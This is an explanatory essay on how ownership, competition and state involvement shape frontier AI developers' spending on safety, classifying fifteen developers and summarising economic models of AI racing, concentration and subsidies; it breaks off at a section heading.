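# Does industrial structure shape how much frontier AI developers invest in safety?

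## What the question asks and how to sort the developers

A frontier developer trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Industrial structure means who owns and controls the developers in a market, how many close rivals there are, and what part the state plays. Some developers answer to a founder, some to stock-market investors and a few to a government, and only some have several rivals close behind them.

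The question is whether industrial structure changes how much frontier AI developers invest in safety. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer puts into finding and reducing the harm its models could do. Time counts because a company that delays a finished model for another month of tests loses a month of sales.

The usual argument is that competition reduces developers' investment in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review to which 96 experts contributed, argues that training a leading model has a large one-time cost (an estimated $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), while answering one more query costs a few cents. The leader can therefore serve a large market quickly, leaving little for the runner-up. If skipping tests could win the lead, developers have a strong incentive to skip them. The report draws on economic theory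 and evidence from other industries, and acknowledges that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking".

A year later, in the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left that sentence out of their discussion of market failures, but they did not cite a study in its place. They wrote that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may" fall behind firms that put speed first, and that there is little evidence on whether the voluntary safety measures of several leading developers work in the long run. So the most widely backed review of the field still relies on an argument from incentives here. This is partly because developers publish little about what they spend on safety, there are few of them to compare, and those with different owners usually also differ in country, age and business.

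### What safety investment buys

Developers spend safety money and time on five main things. Research investigates how models fail and how to train them better. Testing checks a particular model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it. Security protects the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, from theft. Delay allows more time for the other four. These overlap in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

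The five kinds of safety work benefit different people, so it matters which of them a developer pays for. Good security protects the developer's most valuable property, so even an owner who cares only about profit will pay for a fair amount of it. Published research helps rivals about as much as it helps the firm that paid for it. Safeguards against bioweapons mostly protect people outside the firm. Many of the harms that AI could do are what economists call externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. These harms may also arrive late and be hard to trace to one model, which further weakens the developer's reason to prevent them.

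One inequality puts these pieces together. A developer that looks only to its own interest pays for a safeguard when

$$sH + R > C + D$$

where *H* is the reduction in expected harm to everybody, *s* is the share of that harm that would land on the developer (through lawsuits, fines or damage to its business), *R* is the extra custom that a reputation for safety brings, *C* is the direct cost and *D* is what the developer loses through delay. Take some invented figures. A safeguard reduces expected harm by $200 million, and the developer would bear 15% of that, or $30 million. Reputation is worth $10 million. The work costs $30 million and the delay loses $20 million to rivals. The developer compares a gain of $40 million with a cost of $50 million and leaves the safeguard out, even though the public would have gained far more than $50 million from it.

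Without close rivals, the delay loses the developer only $5 million. The cost falls to $35 million, and the developer adopts the safeguard. This is the standard case against competition. But customers with no alternative can't do much to reward a good reputation. If *R* also drops to zero, the gain is $30 million, less than the $35 million cost, and the developer again rejects the safeguard. Having fewer rivals can therefore make a developer more or less likely to adopt a safeguard. Formal models of racing depend on much the same terms.

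Ownership mostly affects *s*. A government that owns a developer might count harm to its citizens as its own loss, which would bring *s* close to one for harm at home. It might equally care so much about beating another country that *D* outweighs everything else. Size can also affect *s*. Bengio warned that a company that whole sectors depend on may expect a government to rescue it and so take more risk, though the evidence for this effect in other industries is mixed.

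### Six questions to ask about a developer

Labels such as "private" and "state-backed" hide most of what the inequality needs. Six questions get at it:

1. Who owns the developer?
2. Who holds the controlling vote?
3. Who supplies the capital?
4. Who is the largest customer?
5. Who can order or stop a release?
6. How many rivals are within a few months of it?

The answers point to one of three structures. A state-directed champion is a developer that a government owns, or funds and steers, to lead in its field. In a competitive private market, several privately controlled developers compete for customers, capital and a technical lead. In a public-private hybrid, private owners and a government share funding, control or purpose.

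Anthropic shows why ownership, votes and capital need separate questions. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and announced the closing of the offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can now buy shares, but buyers get very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to go public, describes a single special share owned by a company of the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share decides the other three.

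On Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4%, but neither stake carries a vote on general matters. Some shareholders, however, also have leverage over the company as its suppliers. Google and six other companies bought stock in a private sale at the time of the listing, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of stock, supplies computing equipment, and offers finance to help Anthropic pay the rent on it. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it fails to pay. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company, but anyone answering the third question should look at the contracts as well as the shareholder list.

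It is less clear who could stop an Anthropic release. The managers can, but the board can overrule them, and the trust chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked like a sound governance body but not a safety body. The trustees' backgrounds fit that description. The four listed by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, are a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. The arrangement can also change, because the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. On paper, Anthropic has more internal checks than most of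 its rivals, but nobody outside it can be sure how they would work in a dispute over a release.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is harder to place because the answers changed within five months. It took its first outside money in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). State investors supplied only 2%, although there had been talk before the deal that a state chip fund would lead it. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan, about 27% of it from state investors. The figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, through a Chinese summary, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

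The state owns just under 5% of DeepSeek, assuming state investors in the second round paid the same price as everyone else. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company registration records from November that put the second-round investors' joint holding at 17.3% of the company. The state investors' 27% share of that round therefore amounts to about 4.7% of DeepSeek, and the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan from the first round adds another 0.2 points.

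In the first round, every outside investor except that national fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang holds, give up its voting rights and agree to a five-year lock-up, which would end early if DeepSeek listed. The fund, an arm of the state, kept its vote. Its 0.25% stake is far too small to win a vote, but the exception suggests that it was not an ordinary investor. Liang, the founder, still controls DeepSeek, but state-owned firms such as China Mobile now have a good deal of money at risk in it.

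The table applies the six questions to fifteen developers. Few of them name their largest customer, so the table gives the main kind of customer. Managers at every developer can hold back a release, so the table lists who else can. Years in brackets mark older figures for stakes that later funding may have diluted.

| Developer | Owners | Controlling vote | Main capital | Main customers | Who else can stop a release | Close rivals | Nearest structure |
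|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, non-profit foundation about 26%, staff and investors (2025) | Foundation appoints the board | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia | ChatGPT subscribers, businesses | Foundation's safety committee | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Private market |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, public; Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Founders 50.1%; trust elects four of seven directors | Share sales, cloud and chip suppliers | Businesses | Board | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Private market |
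| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's two founders, just over half (2025) | Alphabet's profits | Google's own products, cloud customers | Alphabet | OpenAI, Anthropic | Private market |
| Meta | Public shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% (2025) | Own profits, debt | Its own apps | Zuckerberg | Several, US and Chinese | Private market |
| xAI | SpaceX, since 2026 | Elon Musk | SpaceX and its investors | Subscribers, users of X | Musk | Several, US and Chinese | Private market |
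| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Own profits | Cloud customers, its own apps | Internet regulator | Other leading Chinese firms | Private market |
| ByteDance | Global investors about 60%; founder and staff (2025) | Founder, through weighted shares | Own profits | Its own apps, cloud customers | Internet regulator | Other leading Chinese firms | Private market; state holds 1% of a subsidiary |
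| Tencent | Public shareholders; Prosus nearly a quarter (2025) | No majority holder | Own profits | Its own apps, cloud customers | Internet regulator | Other leading Chinese firms | Private market |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng; second-round investors 17.3% | Liang | Liang, Tencent, battery maker CATL, state firms | Paying developers; many users download free | Internet regulator | Other leading Chinese firms | Private market, close to hybrid |
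| Moonshot | Founders, Alibaba, venture funds | Founders (terms unpublished) | Technology firms, venture funds | Subscribers, programmers | Internet regulator | Other leading Chinese firms | Private market |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Founders, public shareholders, venture and state funds | Founders' group is the largest bloc | Hong Kong listing, venture and local-government funds | Chinese companies and public bodies | Internet regulator | Other leading Chinese firms | Private market, close to hybrid |
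| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Government sponsors | Public money | State programmes, research partners | Government sponsors | Many; it trails the leaders | State-directed champion |
| TII, maker of the Falcon models | Abu Dhabi government | Abu Dhabi government | Public money | Public bodies; others download free | Abu Dhabi government | Many; it trails the leaders | State-directed champion |
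| Mistral | Founders, venture funds, chip-equipment maker ASML about 11% (2025) | Founders (terms unpublished) | ASML, venture funds, France's public bank | European companies and governments | Board | Many; it trails the leaders | Private market, close to hybrid |
| Korean national model project | Competing private teams, among them LG and SK Telecom | Each firm's own owners | The firms; the state supplies computing power | Korean firms, public services | Ministry can drop a team from the project | The other teams; foreign leaders are ahead | Public-private hybrid |

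The classification of three rows depends on how strictly one reads "share funding, control or purpose". If any public money makes a developer a hybrid, Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek all qualify, and the category becomes too wide to be very informative. A better test is whether the government could change a release decision *through its position in the developer*, either as a funder the developer can't easily replace or as a holder of decisive votes. The Korean project passes because the ministry can withdraw computing power from a team. A 5% stake in DeepSeek isn't enough for it to pass, but it could in future if state firms supply a quarter of each new funding round and Liang comes to depend on them.

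The private owners are not all alike either. Google DeepMind and Meta draw on advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous amounts of outside money, and the stock market is only one way of getting it. In June 2026 OpenAI, valued at $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, filed confidentially to go public. It had not decided when to list, partly because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to its statement in O'Brien's (2026) *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. A company with a profitable parent can absorb a three-month delay more easily than one that must persuade investors again next year, even if both face the same rivals.

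### China is a market

China has at least nine leading developers that compete with one another, and the most common mistake in this kind of sorting is to enter them as one state champion. Discussion of an "AI race" between two countries encourages this mistake. The developers include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. They compete for the same customers and hire from the same pool of researchers, and their releases often come within weeks of each other. Investors also rank them against one another. In June 2026 Jiang valued Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, at $95 billion, ahead of DeepSeek at $59.2 billion, Moonshot at $30 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion.

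The nine Chinese developers are separate rivals, even though they all operate under one ruling party and one regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must clear a chatbot before the public can use it. The state can give any of these companies an order, regardless of who formally owns it. This is a real difference from the American developers, and the fifth question in the list records it. But each company still has to decide how long to test a model while eight others are trying to overtake it, which is the situation that the argument about competition describes. A researcher who treats China as a single champion will attribute whatever these companies spend or publish to state control, when competition might explain it just as well.

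The same error occurs with smaller countries, whose programmes look like national champions from abroad but contain quite a lot of rivalry. Abu Dhabi has both TII and G42, a technology group with private and state-linked investors. Korea's government deliberately runs a contest, picking several teams and then dropping some in rounds.

### How to measure concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

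$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the percentage share of firm *i* and *N* is the number of firms. (*H* and *s* have different meanings here than in the earlier inequality.) A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one large firm and several small ones scores much higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. For equal firms, the formula simplifies to 10,000/*N*.

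Three equal firms each have 33.3% of the market. The square of each share is about 1,111, and the three squares add up to about 3,333. Nine equal firms each have 11.1%. The square of each share is about 123, and the nine squares add up to about 1,111. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the three-firm market is well above the threshold and the nine-firm market is well below it.

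Treating China's developers as a single firm also distorts the index. Suppose three American leaders and nine Chinese developers have equal shares of one world market. The index for these twelve firms is 833, which is unconcentrated. If the nine Chinese developers are counted as one firm equal in size to each American one, the index rises to 2,500, which is highly concentrated, even though the market hasn't changed. Real data can mislead in the same way. Bengio and colleagues reproduced a count in which 64.5% of notable models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. If the two countries are treated as firms, they alone give an index of about 4,750, higher than three equal companies would.

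The concentration score also depends on which share is used. Revenue is the usual measure, but several developers don't publish it, and Google and Meta use much of their AI inside other products instead of selling it separately. Market value is easier to find. On Jiang's June figures, the four Chinese start-ups score about 3,370, roughly what three equal firms would, largely because Zhipu accounts for 47% of the total. That calculation leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are far larger. The score is also unstable. By November, DeepSeek's second funding round had raised its value to $91.7 billion, although no rival had entered or left the market.

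The plain Herfindahl index also ignores cross-ownership. Google competes with Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it. Tencent trains its own models and put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's rounds, which works out at a little under 4% of the company. A firm that profits from a rival's success has slightly less reason to race against it. Adjusted versions of the index require an estimate of how much influence each stake brings, and here Google's shares carry no general vote and Tencent gave up its votes in the first round.

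A developer's technical lead may matter more for its safety decisions than any of these shares. Suppose a developer in a market of three equal firms wants three more months to test a model. It can take them and still release first if its nearest rival is eight months behind, but if the rival is only two weeks behind, it will release about two and a half months after the rival and lose any first-mover advantage (the extra profit or market share a developer gains by releasing before its rivals). The Herfindahl index is 3,333 in both cases. A market of nine equal firms would score only 1,111, yet a firm with a large technical lead would still have time for extra testing.

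Market share still matters for other parts of safety investment, because revenue pays for research staff and customers' freedom to leave makes a reputation valuable. But delay hurts a developer through lost time, so the sixth question measures the gap between rivals in months. Within a one-month window, OpenAI's close rivals are probably Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A six-month window adds the strongest Chinese developers. Several of these release open weights, so anyone can download the model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model or enforce its own safeguards. Free downloads add almost nothing to a developer's revenue share, but they can still remove a competitor's reason to wait.

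The gap in months is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to compare the dates on which each developer first released a model that reached a given score on a test, but the gap varies with the test chosen. The leading companies have in-house models more capable than any the public can use, as Bengio and colleagues noted, so the gap executives have in mind when they set a release date may be much wider or narrower than the one an outsider can calculate.

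## What economic models say about competition and safety

Economists model an AI race by specifying the players, what each can choose and what each earns. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on which many later models build, the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. The results of these models depend heavily on their assumptions, and a fairly small change in them can make competition improve safety instead of reducing it.

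### The original racing model

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the 2016 model in a few equations. Each team has a capability *c*, the speed at which it could build a transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0, which guarantees a disaster, and 1, which rules one out. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team's payoff is 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much a team minds a rival winning. Losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1 and 40% as bad when *e* = 0.4.

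Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ. That number is also the runner-up's chance of avoiding a disaster, so winning this way is worth at most *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

$$(1-e)\,s \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

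and the leader picks the highest level of safety that satisfies this, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader can afford safety of only 0.2, and disaster follows four times out of five. If *e* is 0.4, the same lead allows safety of 0.5.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it makes a close second more likely. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity (*e*) is 1, the average chance of disaster with *n* teams is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 42% for two teams and 53% for three.

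Sharing the prize reduces enmity, an effect that Bova and colleagues studied. If the winner must give half of the prize to causes that every team values at 60% of winning, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk with two teams drops from 67% to 49%.

The 2016 model's most surprising result is that letting teams see one another's capabilities raises the risk of disaster when the teams are hostile enough. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later studied states racing to field a dangerous military technology, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn they are close. An earlier draft of that work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains that which effect is larger depends on how decisive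 the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The 2016 model assumes the most decisive race possible, in which the slightest lead guarantees a win. In less decisive races, public information is often safer.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Counting the losers' systems makes the modeled race more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker teams that skip more precautions to keep up, and because every team has some reason to rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

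Winning seems to matter a good deal less in today's AI market, where several developers sell similar models side by side, than in the race in the 2016 paper. That correction makes the original result less alarming for AI. The other correction makes it more alarming, because the losers' systems clearly do matter. A second-placed model can help someone build a weapon about as well as the best one.

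### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has a fixed capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting them into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which they call doom, but delays AGI.

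Dividing the same resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI but races anyway. In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm $150 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. The winner can expect $50 billion of gains and $75 billion of losses, for a net loss of $25 billion. But a firm that stays out while a rival wins can expect to lose $75 billion. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each is $50 billion better off winning than letting a rival win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that firms race "because other firms are racing". On this account, a chief executive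 can sincerely ask for regulation and still spend billions on the race.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It can also lower the risk of doom if the number of firms is below the critical number, presumably because a firm that expects to profit from AGI spends some of the resources protecting that profit. Above the critical number, more resources raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. Counting developers isn't enough to tell which side of the critical number a real market is on, because that number depends on things like the size of the prize and the damage a catastrophe would do.

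Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public entrant that puts safety ahead of speed, such as a government project, can improve outcomes in some environments. If the public project wins, the result is safer. Private firms may also become more careful once one rival is not trying to beat them.

The same project would achieve nothing in the 2016 model. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and full enmity, a public team that insisted on complete safety would score zero or less, so it would almost never win and the private teams could ignore it. To have an effect, a public entrant needs a real chance of coming first, which requires either a lot of resources or a race in which the fastest team doesn't always win.

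### How much time a common rule would add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify competitive pressure using a model of three frontier AI companies, or labs. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In his baseline, racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every lab, would extend it to 69 months.

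Each lab chooses only the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A lab can therefore invest more in safety only by slowing its capability research. Delay helps because knowledge about safety accumulates every month, so researchers know more by the time each dangerous level of capability arrives. Delay also adds risk, because the world spends more months at each level. Gan assumes in the baseline that the benefit outweighs the added risk.

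In one model, a lab that survives the takeoff period has some baseline value, and the winner also gets a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He calls this the lab's hurdle:

$$\text{hurdle} = r + (N-1)\,r + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

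Here *r* is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later (0.25%). *N* is the number of labs (3), π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half), and κ is how strongly the contest rewards early arrival (0.075 a month). The three terms are 0.25%, 0.50% and 7.5%, and add up to about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, only the first term remains. The second term comes from an externality. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so the reduction in danger must be three times as large before the lab will slow down. The third term comes from the contest, because a lab that slows down alone loses some of its chance of the prize to rivals. If all the labs slow down together, their odds don't change. Labs under the common rule therefore accept delays that racing labs reject, because the hurdle for racing labs is 33 times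 as high.

Removing the contest and the externality separately gives four cases. (The 37 months come from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| Case | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
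| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points, or 91%, and leaves about 6 points for the externality. Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, or 42 points, and leaves 27 points, or 39%, for the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

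The split varies this much because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. The 91% figure is therefore best quoted alongside the 39%.

All of these numbers describe an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. He then set κ at whatever value made the labs choose that half. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and the 69 months is an output. Setting κ this way also makes the commercial contest account for whatever the other forces don't explain, so the exercise can't test whether the contest is why labs move fast. It does show that if labs would race this hard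 despite this much danger, impatience and the externality can't be the whole reason.

The result depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share drops to 44% and the externality becomes the larger cause. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the externality alone would push the labs past 50%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous, but someone who holds a typical survey view still has little reason to accept Gan's split.

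In the baseline, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into research and take 28 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs put in the maximum of 95% and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. A single lab would have no rival to beat and nobody to push its risks onto, so its hurdle would be the same as under a common rule. These figures rest on the convenient assumption that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't grow with the number of labs. When Gan gives each lab its own fixed amount of danger, labs need not race harder as their number rises, but the total risk still increases in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

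In Gan's model, when labs are required to do more safety research, they offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If each lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same amount of research would bring the risk down to 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in this model it could lower risk only by increasing safety research.

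In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs are much less open. They publish late and withhold some findings, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. Open weights let a rival use a finished AI model without learning everything about how the developer made it.

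In Gan's model, labs choose one speed and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, and more likely as the gap grows. In the simplest class of strategies, where firms respond only to the current state of the race, both firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If the firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, holding back becomes harder to sustain.

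### Models in which competition delays release or improves safety

Fear of losing the market pushes firms to release early, but a firm can also gain by letting a rival go first and watching what happens. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models both incentives. Two firms each have a new AI model that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model now, or test it for one period and then decide. Release reveals whether a model is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market even after its rival enters.

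In this numerical example, two firms have models so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with even odds. A firm alone in the market earns $100 million a period from a safe model, while an unsafe model causes an accident that costs the firm $130 million. If both firms are in the market, they split the profit or the cost equally. In the first version, a firm that releases alone keeps 90% of the market afterwards, and a period of testing always catches an unsafe model. In the second, the early firm keeps 55%, and testing catches 80% of unsafe models. The table shows one firm's expected profit over the two periods, in millions of dollars.

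| What the firm and its rival do | Early firm keeps 90%, perfect test | Early firm keeps 55%, test catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Firm releases, rival waits | 30 | 12.5 |
| Firm waits, rival releases | 5 | 22.5 |
| Both wait and test | 25 | 13.3 |

In the first version, a firm that releases alone earns $190 million if the models are safe ($100 million and then $90 million) and loses $130 million if they are unsafe. Its entry is the average of the two, $30 million.

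In the first version, the firm should release now whatever its rival does. It expects $30 million instead of $25 million if the rival tests, and $17.5 million instead of $5 million if the rival releases. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and expect $17.5 million each, although they would have expected $25 million each if both had tested. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because rivals might, leaving all worse off than if none had. In the second version, the firm should wait whatever its rival does. It expects $22.5 million instead of $17.5 million if the rival releases, and $13.3 million instead of $12.5 million if the rival waits. Both therefore wait, each hoping the other will try out the market, and expect $13.3 million each, less than the $17.5 million each would have expected if both had released.

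Choi and colleagues call the second outcome insufficient entry, but they judge it only by the firms' joint profits. If an accident would badly harm outsiders, the public may be better off when both firms wait. The public does worse when one firm releases first and the other waits, because the cautious firm then learns from an accident that harms other people. The model also assumes that a withdrawn product does no further harm, which is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers but not for open weights.

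The size of the first-mover advantage mostly determines which outcome the real market is closer to. Choi and colleagues give three reasons to think it is large. Early users supply data that improve the model, a developer with better internal models can build the next one faster, and customers are reluctant to switch once an AI system knows their habits. They also cite doubts that the data matter much once learning levels off. For frontier developers, the advantage from better internal models seems the most important, since AI now does a growing share of AI research. When first-mover advantages already push firms to rush, greater similarity between their models makes rushing more likely, because both firms then tend to have a safe product and have to compete for the same customers.

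A firm with no rival may still release a model too early. Suppose a monopolist has a model with a 30% chance of being unsafe, and one period of testing would show for certain whether it is. An accident does $1 billion of damage, of which the firm pays $130 million, and consumers gain as much from a safe model as the firm earns. The firm expects to make $101 million if it releases now and $70 million if it tests first, so it skips the test. Society would expect to lose $20 million from the early release and gain $140 million from waiting. In this example, liability of $500 million would align the firm's interests with the public's. The monopolist releases early because others bear most of the damage, whereas Gan's single lab is patient because a catastrophe would destroy everything it owns.

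Competition can also raise safety spending directly, if customers or firms bear the consequences of failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. His example is travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot that might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add its own training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines and lost reputation, while the provider bears no direct cost.

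Safety training lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take business from its rivals. In Tsoy's formula, if two firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and each has costs of 0.5, a firm that cuts its costs by a tenth raises its own profit by 36% and lowers its rival's by 13%. The two firms together gain less than the investing firm does alone, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider's training, by contrast, improves every firm's product, but bargaining gives the provider only part of the extra profit, so it may invest too little.

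Frontier developers are usually the provider in this arrangement, so the encouraging half of the result is mostly about their customers. It applies more directly to developers that sell their own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Customers notice these failures and can leave. A travel agency has no commercial reason to care whether the model behind its chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen, even when it competes with other agencies.

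### Cheaper computing power

Governments often support AI by providing computing power, and many proposals to slow AI down also target computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine how its price affects safety. In their model, developers competing for a prize buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. In the basic version, any developer's system can cause a disaster that harms them all.

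The answer depends on three quantities. α measures how well safety improves as a developer spends more computing power on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. For identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers safety when

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and raises it when θ is smaller than that. With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer then uses four times as much computing power for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the odds that its system causes no disaster fall by about 29%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 41%. A self-driving car is an example of a low θ, because nobody will buy one that performs well and crashes.

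This complicates the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that extra resources are safer when there are few firms. In their model, whether extra resources increase or reduce safety depends on the number of firms, while in this model it depends on the technology. A government that provides cheap computing power would need to know something about both the number of firms and the technology.

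Helping one developer has different effects from helping all of them. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it spends freely on safety without worrying about the race. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely by turning a comfortable lead into a close race. Backing the more careful developer usually helps if it is much more careful than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more careful.

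In this model, partial support for a state-directed champion may be worse than none, and full support works only because it ends the competition. The model also includes no foreign rival beyond the subsidy's reach, and it assumes that the champion fears a disaster.

### Whether one firm's restraint slows its rivals

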